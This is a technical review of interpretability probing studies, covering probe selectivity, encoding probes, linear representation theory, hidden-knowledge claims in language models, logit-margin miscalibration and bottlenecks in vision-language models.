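A selective probe with a short code can still find a property that plays no part in the network's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders for the same premise-and-hypothesis task as in SNLI. These networks turn a sentence into a single list of numbers. Earlier researchers had probed such encoders for the tense of the main verb and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. They often took a high score as a sign that the encoder relied on the property.

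Ravichander and colleagues trained encoders on sentence pairs that tense could not help to classify, because it never varied. From MultiNLI, a collection of about 393,000 training pairs, they selected the 69,652 in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense. For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally many pairs of any tense. They then trained probes with one hidden layer of 200 units to identify tense, using separate sentences in both tenses. The words that revealed the tense differed between the probe's training and test data, so the probe could not succeed by memorising them.

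Across four types of encoder, the probes read tense with 78.4% to 82.8% accuracy after past-only training and 80.4% to 82.9% after unrestricted training. Guessing would give 50%. The results were similar for encoders trained only on singular subjects or only on singular objects. For all three properties, no encoder's score differed by more than three points between restricted and unrestricted training. Someone with only the probe scores could not have identified the encoders for which tense was useless.

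Ravichander and colleagues selected the past-tense sentences using a parser and simple rules. These matched the existing labels on the probing data about 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got through. The experiment shows that we cannot tell from a probe score whether a property was useful in training. We still don't know whether the unrestricted encoders used tense, since they could have ignored it even where it varied.

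Much of the information about tense came from the encoders' starting word vectors, GloVe, which other researchers had trained on a large amount of text. When Ravichander and colleagues replaced these with random vectors and trained on the full MultiNLI data, accuracy on tense fell from 74.6–83.7% to 60.1–63.0%. Probing an encoder that starts from pretrained vectors therefore measures the results of two rounds of training. Even with random starting vectors, probes detected tense equally well after past-only and unrestricted training, at 61% to 64%.

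An artificial task removes the doubts about how sentences were selected. Premises and hypotheses were strings of the letters "a" and "b", and a hypothesis counted as entailed if it began with the same letter as the premise. Ravichander and colleagues then inserted the letter "c" somewhere after the first letter, and later probed for its presence. In one version, they added it to a random half of the strings, so that it was noise. In others, they added it to premises beginning with "a", to all strings beginning with "a", or to pairs where the premise entailed the hypothesis. In the last version, a model could identify entailment from "c" alone, without comparing the first letters.

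The encoder solved all four versions perfectly. A separate classifier detected "c" with 90.3% accuracy when the letter was irrelevant and 100% when it fully determined the answer. Smaller encoders retained less information about "c", which suggests that spare capacity plays a part. Training did not reward the encoder for discarding the letter. Larger probes did not necessarily detect it better, so a powerful probe is not the explanation.

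Ravichander and colleagues also tried to remove information about the letter "c" by training the encoder against an adversarial classifier that tried to detect it. In the noise version, the adversarial classifier's accuracy dropped to chance or below. But a new classifier trained afterwards still reached at least 94.5% at every setting, more than without adversarial training. The encoder had learned to make one classifier fail without losing the information. Testing whether a model uses the information requires an intervention such as amnesic probing, which erases what a probe has found.

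These encoders were small, and most were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word. Ravichander and colleagues did not test transformers, the architecture behind BERT, GPT-2 and most later language models, but their objection does not depend on the architecture. They recommend baselines that separate the effects of pretraining from those of the main task.

### Predicting activations from properties

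Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing to separate a property from its confounds, for instance the part of speech from the word itself. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the activations from a set of properties. They measure its error as the unexplained variance,

UV = 1 − R²

which is the share of the variation in the activations that the regression fails to predict. They then leave out one property and fit the regression again. The rise in UV is what that property contributed beyond all the others. If part of speech added nothing once the regression knew the word, leaving it out would not raise the error, however well an ordinary probe could decode it.

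The method was applied to BERT and to wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers. In the basic version of wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy at the best layer and the speech sound with 70.3%. These scores suggest that the speaker matters more, although the two tasks are not equally hard. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds contributed more than the speaker's identity. In a version fine-tuned to identify speakers, the upper layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker. An ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds there, but they accounted for a negligible share of the variance.

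In BERT, grammatical properties improved the prediction even when the regression already had a vector for each word. Shen and colleagues conclude that correlations with words cannot fully explain why probes decode grammar, which is evidence against the most sceptical reading of the control-task results. But their word vectors do not fully capture word identity. A linear classifier recovered the part of speech from them only 62.8% of the time, so the grammatical labels may have supplied information about the words that the vectors lacked. The grammatical properties also included each word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives as input, so some of the improvement may come from position rather than grammar.

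Rankings of different properties also depend on how the researcher describes each property. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors for wav2vec2 from 100 numbers to 25, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution. For this reason, they consider comparisons of the same property across models more reliable. The speaker results are comparisons of this kind. Fine-tuning for speech recognition reduced the contribution of speaker identity, and fine-tuning for speaker identification greatly increased it.

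With an encoding probe, a property should explain variation that its known correlates do not, as well as have a high decoding score, before it is treated as a major part of what a layer represents. But the method only measures activations, not their effect on the output. A property can account for a lot of variance and have no effect, and a small component can in principle determine the answer.

### Why linear probes work so often

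Deep networks are nonlinear, so the success of linear probes needs an explanation. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) look for one in the architecture of transformers. Attention moves information between words through fixed tables of weights, and a final table converts the last activation into a score for every possible next word. These steps are linear, like a linear probe.

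Suppose that such a step reads a property as the weighted sum w·h(c), where h(c) is the activation in context c. If two contexts have the same value of the property and must produce the same result, then

w·(h(c₁) − h(c₂)) = 0

The two activations must have the same component along w, but they can differ in any direction at right angles to it. If a later linear step extracts the country from the activations for "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille", those activations should therefore share a component for France. Saurez and colleagues call this result the Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem. Jiang and colleagues had earlier attributed linear structure to how language models are trained instead.

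The theorem applies only to properties that a linear step can recover, because Saurez and colleagues make this part of their definition of a "communicable" feature. It shows what follows if a network passes on a property linearly, but it cannot show whether a network does so for tense or any other particular property. It also doesn't cover nonlinear steps, such as the one attention uses to select which words to take information from.

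One experiment replaced the final linear step of a two-layer transformer with a small nonlinear network and trained the whole model to do division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The model reached about 95% accuracy on new problems, while a linear probe on the activations entering the final step reached only about 20%. Those activations must have contained the information, because the model used them to produce correct answers. In some training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as earlier studies of such arithmetic had found, and the linear probe succeeded too. A model with a nonlinear final step can therefore develop linear structure but does not need it.

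Saurez and colleagues also classified text without training a probe. They took the activation for the word "France" as the direction for that country, did the same for four other countries, and checked which direction best matched a phrase such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In the eight-billion-parameter language model LLaMA3-8B, this was 83.0% accurate, against 20% for guessing. The classifier has no trained weights, so it cannot have memorised the task, which was Hewitt and Liang's concern about probes. The 83.0% is somewhat inflated, because it comes from whichever of the model's many attention components scored best. On six emotions, accuracy was 52.4%.

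If the theory is right, the failure of a well-trained linear probe on a standard transformer would be stronger evidence that no linear step reads the property directly from that layer, although a nonlinear step might. A linear probe's success would be as ambiguous as before, because the model may never use a linear step to read the property, even if one could.

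## Language models that answer wrongly while the right answer is readable inside

When a language model gets a question wrong, a probe on its activations can often still pick out the right answer. Researchers commonly describe this as the model knowing more than it says. To test that description, they have to compare the activations with everything the output reveals, which is more than the words the model writes. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. It can therefore write a wrong answer while giving the right one a high probability.

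### Ranking answers from the inside and the outside

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) reports results from linear probes trained to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The tests covered four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, including trivia, maths and film reviews, and the models could answer in full sentences. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, they reached an AUC of 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths. Using the lowest logit among the answer's tokens as the predictor, without a probe, gave 0.75 and 0.71. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where the probes reached 0.83 on trivia and 0.95 on maths, compared with 0.79 and 0.89 for the lowest logit.

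Detecting a wrong answer does not require identifying the right one, so Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose among them. This improved accuracy on all three tasks. On trivia, it hardly helped where the model was already mostly right, but it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions where the model usually repeated one wrong answer or varied between a right and a wrong one. However, a probe trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than the logits alone.

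Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, gave the claim a precise definition. They take a question q, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and a function S that scores each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, relative to S, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

K = (number of pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)) / (number of all pairs)

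An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external one.

The researchers tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and a second language model marked them. The samples lacked the correct answer for 64% of the questions, so the researchers added it. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

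One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. The two correct and four wrong answers made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of generating the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight. Averaged across all models and question types, K was 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

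On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A preference for likely answers cannot explain this. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions where the model's first answer was correct, which, if anything, should have biased the probe towards answers the model readily gives. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the samples had included the missing correct answers.

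The definition of hidden knowledge compares the probe with every possible external score, but the experiment tests only three. The probe also learned from labelled answers, while the external scores involved no training, so a small classifier trained on the three scores would have been a fairer comparison. P(True) was the best of the three in every setting, and it accounts for the small gap between the probe and the external scores in Llama. How much knowledge counts as hidden therefore depends partly on how researchers question the model.

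### Errors in sums, stored words and causal questions

Arithmetic answers can be checked exactly, without a second model to grade them. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers, such as 652+185. They recorded the activation at the equals sign, just before the answer, and probed it for the first digit of the result, where most of the errors occur. Their 800 sums were balanced between those the model got right and those it got wrong.

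In the last layers, probes predicted the digit the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy. Other probes predicted the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. Since the model got about half of the sums wrong, these probes must have found the correct digit in at least roughly 80% of its errors. A very small probe did as well as a network with a hidden layer. It projects the activation h onto a plane and reads the digit from the angle, like the hand of a clock:

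digit = (10 / 2π) · atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h)

A probe that arranged the digits along a straight line did poorly.

The two numbers in the prompt determine the correct digit, so the probe might have done the sum itself. Sun and colleagues checked this at layer 5, where probes decoded the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. A probe able to add the numbers should have found the correct result there too, but probes for the result succeeded only in much deeper layers. The probes therefore probably did not do the whole sum, though they may have finished a calculation the model had partly done. Sun and colleagues suggest that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, and do not claim that the activations contain a clean copy of the correct answer.

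Most error detectors that compared the two predicted digits were over 90% accurate. Without further training, the probes also detected errors in the written-out steps of word problems with over 80% accuracy. When the researchers asked the model to redo the steps the probes had flagged, it corrected up to 11% of the wrong ones and made none of the right ones wrong.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, studied questions whose answer is in the prompt. A typical prompt set KEY1 to "apple", set KEY2 to "banana" after some filler text, and, after more filler, required the model to give KEY1's value. The filler repeated the wrong word several times. The possible answers were about 50 single-token words. Karim and colleagues call errors on such tasks procedural hallucinations, because the model fails to follow a procedure even though it has all the facts.

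The study used logits to separate errors in which the model attempted an answer from those in which it did not. An error counted as an attempt if the highest logit belonged to a wrong word from the list of possible answers, rather than to a token outside the list. With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of the prompts correctly, and 64% of its errors were wrong words from the list. On those errors, a linear probe on the last layer identified the correct word with an accuracy of 0.739, against about 0.02 for guessing. Probe accuracy was only 0.019 at the input and 0.083 halfway through the network.

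Accuracy fell to 0.390 with 512 filler tokens. In a harder task, the prompt gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first. The probe reached 0.354 on this task with 256 filler tokens and 0.124 with 512, so in the hardest condition it missed the correct word in almost nine out of ten of the model's errors. In those cases, the information was either gone or in a form that a linear probe could not read.

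Karim and colleagues also repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. The model can evidently do the task when the word is nearby. But each repetition adds another copy of the answer, so the improvement does not show that the model could have used the information already in its activations.

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used 80 questions whose prompts contradict common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained linear probes only on questions that agreed with common sense, then tested them on the contradictory ones. In nine models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probes were at least 96.9% accurate, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were 35.0% to 52.5% accurate. The larger models' answers were little better. The probes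 scored 30 to 36 points higher than on a control task.

Accuracy depended heavily on the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B was 26.3% accurate when it had to confirm the causal claim with yes or no, but 98.8% accurate when it chose between two arrows labelled A and B, one from cause to effect and the other in reverse. The correct arrow was always A, so a preference for the letter A would have raised accuracy. Such a preference doesn't fully explain the result, because accuracy stayed below 40% when A and B stood for "yes" and "no". Ding and Zhang conclude that the model represents the causal direction but fails to express it as a yes or no.

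### A model that answers yes to everything

A model's output can contain the right answer to a yes-or-no question even when the model answers wrongly. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. They applied each of 30 patterns of logical proof to 20 everyday subjects, which gave 600 valid conclusions. They then changed the meaning of each conclusion once to produce 600 invalid ones. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50%.

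They then trained linear probes on 29 of the 30 proof patterns and tested them on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern. The probes reached an AUC of 0.964. They also separated valid conclusions from invalid ones built from nearly the same words, with an AUC of 0.897. Taken alone, these results make the small model a clear case of hidden knowledge.

Villuri and colleagues next examined the logit margin, the difference between the model's scores for its two possible answers:

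m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = u·h

Here h is the last activation, and u is the difference between the two weight rows that turn h into the scores for YES and NO. If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin m is above zero. Without a probe or any training, the margin ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information the probe found had reached the output.

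The margin was above zero for every conclusion, valid or not, so the model always answered YES. On average, the margin lay 4.6 standard deviations above the threshold. Adding the same amount to every margin does not change AUC, which depends only on their order, but it can change accuracy, which depends on which side of zero each margin falls. A model can therefore rank the conclusions well and still answer at chance level, like the network described earlier that always prefers the first of two answers.

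If the offset is the problem, a different threshold should solve it. Villuri and colleagues replaced the rule m > 0 with m > τ. They fitted τ, a single number, on 29 proof patterns and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. They obtained the same 81.0% by setting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid but does not require individual labels.

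Showing the model four solved examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC of the margin barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples seem mainly to have shifted the margins rather than improved the model's judgment of the conclusions. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than a new threshold could achieve.

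The probe's advantage over the margin shrank in larger models of the same family:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, forced choice of YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

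The 8B model's free answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who saw only the score might have mistaken this for a failure of logic.

To test whether the offset also explains why wording affects accuracy, the researchers ran five models with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. In the 90 combinations whose labels were meaningful words, larger offsets went with lower accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the AUC of the margin varied much less. In one of the 30 combinations that used arbitrary letters as labels, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it ranked nearly all the pairs the wrong way round, and a new threshold cannot correct that.

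A weakness of the logic task is that a changed conclusion can sound odd by itself, so a probe may detect it without the premises. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, the probes still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. On conclusions that were merely negated, the probes reached 0.933 without premises. The premises mattered most when the invalid conclusion swapped the roles of two things, as in exchanging who did what to whom, where the AUC was 0.915 with premises and 0.592 without. So the model does compute something about validity, but part of the 0.964 reflects how plausible a sentence sounds.

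### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to distinguish three reasons why a model may answer at chance level. The model is miscalibrated if its margin has a high AUC but an offset puts all the margins on one side of the threshold. The answer is concealed if the probe has a high AUC but the margin's AUC is close to 0.5. The activations then contain the answer, but the model's final step uses the wrong direction to read it out, so no threshold will help. The answer is absent if both AUCs are low, although this shows only that a linear probe cannot find it.

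Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated on the logic task, with a little concealment. Valid and invalid conclusions lay 1.72 standard deviations apart along the direction that the model uses to answer, compared with 2.28 along the probe's direction. The two distances were equal in the 4B model, but its answers still did not reflect some of the information inside it. The probe correctly judged 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model got wrong.

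This kind of diagnosis is useful only if it can also come out negative. The researchers therefore built a maze task in which the proposed answer alone does not reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model must judge whether a given end position is right. Each wrong position was the true end of another path with the same number of moves, so right and wrong positions were equally common. A probe that was not given the moves scored exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

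Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe, and the study classed this as absence. The probe had 1,600 examples and did not produce a spurious signal. For paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe. This gap of 0.118 is larger than the one on the logic task and is the best evidence of concealment in the study, but the probe was far from reliable.

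Most earlier claims about hidden knowledge rest on answers that the model writes itself. Villuri and colleagues also started this way, asking models to write the conclusion of a proof and probing for correctness. Ten features of the visible text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. With labels from keyword matching, the text features reached an AUC of 0.870 on new proof patterns and the probes 0.856. When two strong language models judged the conclusions instead, the text features led by 12 to 13 points for the 4B model (0.947 against 0.818 under the stricter marking).

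This happened because these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which is easy to spot from the text alone. The keyword labels also depended partly on these visible features, so a probe could learn to predict the marking method. This artefact persisted in the test on new proof patterns. The activations may have contained more, but this kind of experiment could not show it.

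Villuri and colleagues go further and write that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their data support this for their own yes-or-no tasks, which use synthetic English text and models of up to 8 billion parameters, but not for the earlier studies. Orgad and colleagues compared their probes with logits by AUC, which a constant offset cannot change. Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question, so even an offset that varied between questions would cancel out. Something other than a badly placed threshold must explain why the probes ranked answers better.

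The explanation for the 40% gap could still lie in the output. A model may favour some answers because they are common phrases, and correcting for this might bring its ranking closer to the probe's. Visible features of the answers could also matter, although the short names in Gekhman and colleagues' test have fewer of them than a half-finished conclusion does. Villuri and colleagues did not test either possibility on the original questions, so the gap is evidence only that the probe beat three particular output scores.

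The natural baseline for the stored words in Karim and colleagues' prompts is how often the correct word had the second-highest logit. Each of the simpler prompts contained only one strong competitor, so if the correct word usually came second, anyone with the logits could recover it without a probe by discarding the competitor.

### Whether an offset explains the causal questions

Ding and Zhang's results look more like concealment. Ding and Zhang used a logit lens to test whether the decodable signal already functioned as an answer within the model. This method applies the model's last normalisation and output step to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. The resulting yes-or-no answers were only 50.0% to 58.3% accurate. They infer that the output pathway does not yet use the signal as an answer at that depth.

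However, the two studies measured different things. The logit-lens figures are accuracies at the model's usual threshold. At that threshold, Qwen3-0.6B would have scored 50.0% at its last layer on the logic task, even though its margin had an AUC of 0.887. An accuracy near 50% could therefore mean either that the margin carries no information about the answer or that it does but is shifted by a large offset.

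An offset toward yes is plausible for several of the nine models. Qwen2.5-1.5B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B answered yes to all 80 questions, and Mistral-7B to 95% of them. The two models that always answered yes scored exactly 47.5%, which is the share of questions whose right answer was yes. This counts against Ding and Zhang's argument that blind yes answers would not produce the accuracies they observed.

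This explanation fits other models poorly. Qwen2.5-7B answered yes to 70% of the questions and was 50% accurate. These figures imply that it answered yes to 27 of the 38 questions where yes was right and to 29 of the 42 where no was right. If its margin had ranked the questions well, its 56 yes answers would have included nearly all of the 38. Qwen2.5-32B answered yes 15 times and was right 6 of those times. Moving the threshold would probably do little to improve either model's accuracy. If the probe really reads the causal answer, the two models' margins don't reflect it.

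The probe may partly be reading the format of the question, since Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the label they trained it on partly coincides with that format. When they trained a probe on one wording and tested it on four others, average accuracy was 67.2%, and for some pairs of wordings it was no better than chance. They rely instead on a more carefully controlled set of questions, which separates a direct cause from a common cause and from correlation without causation. On these questions, both the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model's own answers were perfect. The result shows that a probe can track causal direction, but it does not reproduce the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's.

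Their interventions were also inconclusive. When they removed the direction that distinguishes a question from its reverse in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the model's output probabilities for the two questions shrank by 96%. The output step therefore depends on this direction, at least on questions that agree with common sense. But shifting activations along the same direction had no measurable effect on accuracy.

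In another test, they took 42 wrongly answered questions and replaced the last activation with one from a correctly answered commonsense question. This produced 24 right answers, compared with 13 when the activation came from a random question. But after the last layer, the next token depends on that activation alone, so the model was giving the other question's answer. The result is weak evidence about whether the model could have used its own information.

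The most useful missing measurement is the AUC of the yes-or-no margin at the last layer, on a set of questions where some right answers are yes and others are no. Others could calculate it from the probabilities Ding and Zhang have released for individual questions. A value close to the probe's AUC would suggest miscalibration, and a value near 0.5 would suggest concealment, provided that the probe is sound. Researchers should also compare the margin with a probe on the same last-layer activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on the last layer reached 95.0% on commonsense questions, so the signal it reads is still present just before the output step.

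Fitting a threshold on some wordings and testing it on others would check the diagnosis directly. Ding and Zhang tried a related correction, Platt scaling, which adjusts both the threshold and the slope of the probabilities. It made the model answer yes more often, and they dismissed the change as an artefact of moving the threshold. Yes was the right answer to every question in their test, so any shift towards yes would look like an improvement, and the test could neither confirm nor rule out miscalibration.

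The probe needs to be compared with a classifier that is given only the wording of the question. If that classifier did equally well on wordings it wasn't trained on, the probe's 96.9% score would no longer be evidence that the model had computed the causal answer, and models such as Qwen2.5-7B might answer wrongly because they lack that answer.

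## Vision-language models that encode what they fail to report

Vision-language models answer questions about images, and they too can give a wrong answer while a probe recovers the right one from their activations. Researchers can locate the failure by probing each part of the model separately. An image encoder divides the image into small patches and computes an activation for each. A projection converts these activations into image tokens, which are lists of numbers in the format the language model takes as input. The language model processes these tokens together with the question and writes the answer. In some designs, the language model instead receives the encoder's output through extra attention layers.

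Probing a vision-language model before and after the projection can suggest where an error arises but can't prove it, because a probe may fail when the information is present or succeed when the model can't use the information. Success on the encoder's activations followed by failure after the projection suggests a problem in the projection. If the probe succeeds at both stages and the model still answers wrongly, that suggests a problem in the language model.

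### Probing stage by stage

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on activations from the encoder, the projection and the language model's output. They first averaged the activations over all patches or tokens, and they used shuffled labels as a control. The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. Random guessing would score about 7% on breeds and species and 25% on the last two tasks.

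| Task | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Output probe | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad object categories | 98.0% | 97.5% | 92.8% | 93.6% |
| Dog breeds and bird species | 92.1% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 27.3% |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0% | 94.0% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2% | 51.0% | 61.0% | 63.0% |

A probe trained on labelled photographs of dogs has an advantage over the model, which must name each breed from its earlier training. The output probe had the same advantage but still did little better than the written answers, so by the end of the network the breed had become hard to read even for a trained classifier. In Karim and colleagues' experiments on text models, by contrast, a probe on the last layer often still found the correct word. InstructBLIP, another model from 2023, came closer to that pattern on bird species, where the output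 probe scored 60.7% and the written answers 13.0%.

A larger language model helped only partly. The 34-billion-parameter LLaVA-NEXT named 49.4% of the dog breeds correctly, while the probe on its projection reached 86.9%. Chandhok and colleagues attribute the gap to the joint fine-tuning of the projection and the language model, since only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning examples concerned dog breeds.

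On spatial arrangement, LLaVA-1.5's written answers scored 63.0%, better than the encoder probe. The encoder's output must have contained more about the arrangement than the probe extracted, because a language model cannot recover information about an image that the encoder has discarded. General expectations about where objects tend to be do not explain the score, since a language model without any image scored 25.6% on the same questions. Chandhok and colleagues instead conclude that the encoder fails to capture how objects are arranged and that the language model makes up for some of the loss.

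Averaging is a likely reason, because swapping the activations of two patches leaves the average unchanged. A probe on the average can therefore use an object's location only if the individual activations themselves encode it. Unlike the language model, the probe also didn't receive the question.

### What a failed probe shows

An experiment on 3D reasoning from October 2026 shows that a failed probe can be misleading. Researchers showed models two opposite views of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and asked for the number of blocks of each colour. An answer counted as correct only if every number was right. People answered correctly 93.3% of the time, while the best of 16 models did so 7.2% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, scored 3.0%.

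The researchers first trained linear probes on averaged patch activations from 14 image encoders, using 100 objects. These probes recovered the complete counts for at most 3.5% of the objects. The same kind of probe worked well for simpler properties. On the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the number of different colours and 0.92 with the number of visible floors. The method therefore seemed sound, and the results suggested that the encoders did not retain exact counts.

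A second set of probes refuted that conclusion. These probes used attention to select relevant patches instead of averaging them all, and were trained on 800 objects. They recovered the complete counts for 61.7% of the test objects from the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B and for 44.7% from that of Gemma4-31B. They also recovered the counts for 65.0% from the output of Qwen3.5-27B's projection, so the information reached the language model's input. Accuracy was still rising at 800 training objects, which suggests that the activations contain more information than even these probes recovered.

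A failed probe thus shows only that one type of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, could not extract a property from one summary of the activations. Successfully probing for related properties rules out some technical faults, but it did not prevent the wrong conclusion here. A pair of images that have different answers but produce the same activations would be stronger evidence that the property is absent.

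The more powerful readout has the same problem as decoding from the retina. A probe that selects patches and learns from 800 examples may do some of the counting itself, so its success does not show that the encoder computed the totals.

The researchers also fine-tuned the language model of Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples while keeping the encoder and projection frozen, which raised its accuracy on complete counts from 3.0% to 68.6%. A language model can therefore use the projection's output, but it may first have to learn how. The fine-tuned model acts as a very powerful probe, and its success does not show what went wrong in the original model.

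### Reading positions from a chart

Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, found that the encoders of three open models (LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3) represent the exact positions of points in scatter plots. The plots had up to 16 points on an eight-by-eight grid, each with its own combination of shape and colour. For every layer, they trained 16 linear probes, each to predict the coordinates of one object, such as the red square. They held out a quarter of the grid positions for testing, so the probes could not succeed by memorising them.

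In all three encoders, the probes were 100% accurate, even for plots on which the model answered wrongly. Results in the language layers varied:

- In LLaMA-3.2, accuracy rose gradually, with a jump after the first layer that receives visual information, but never reached the encoder's level.
- In LLaVA-OneVision, it dropped sharply and did not recover.
- In InternVL3, it stayed fairly high throughout.

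The models' own ability to list the coordinates followed a similar pattern. InternVL3 was nearly perfect even on crowded plots, while LLaMA-3.2 fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on the most crowded, and LLaVA-OneVision from 60% to 20%. The correspondence is suggestive at best, because there are only three models and they differ in many ways. Tartaglini and colleagues think the main bottleneck is where the encoder passes information to the language model. They also note that the language model may process the positions nonlinearly, which alone could lower a linear probe's accuracy.

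Giving the models the correct coordinates as text tests more directly whether reading the points was the obstacle. This substantially improved the answers of LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision to simple questions, such as the distance between two points or the mean of all points. Scores were still imperfect, so extracting positions is not the only difficulty. On plots of 16 to 128 points, where the models had to judge correlations or clusters, supplying the correct coordinates made performance worse.

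Insufficient training on the task explains part of the failure. Fine-tuning on 100,000 examples raised accuracy by 18.5 to 23.5 percentage points, to between 77.7% and 85.9%. Tartaglini and colleagues think the remaining errors reflect limits in the architecture, but better training might reduce them further.

### Answers that stay the same when the image changes

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, tested six open vision-language models by blurring the part of an image that a question asks about. An automatic detector located the object named in the question, and a second program traced its outline. The study then compared the probabilities the model gave to each possible next token before and after the blur:

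VSI = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / p′(t) ), summed over all tokens t

Here p(t) is the probability of token t with the original image and p′(t) is its probability with the blurred one. The Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI) is zero if the blur changes nothing. On three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the questions had a VSI below 0.05, depending on the model and the benchmark. In a test of 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the whole image left only 6% below 0.05.

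For 83 questions on which Qwen3-VL-8B was insensitive to visual changes, Zhang trained linear probes on each model's encoder to distinguish blurred images from originals. The probes were 72% to 79% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, but each model's most probable token changed on only 2% to 11% of the questions. In a comparison group of highly sensitive questions, the probes were 86% to 91% accurate and the most probable token changed much more often, so the same language models can respond to visual changes.

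Zhang subtracts the share of changed tokens from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 for every model. This exaggerates the disconnect. A probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, so a model whose output never changed would show a gap of 0.5 even if its encoder had registered nothing. Zhang also chose the 83 questions because one model's output hardly changed on them, so a low share of changed tokens is unsurprising for that model. It is also unsurprising for the others, since the models tend to be insensitive to the same questions. The probes were also more accurate on the comparison group, so the encoder probably registered the blur more clearly there.

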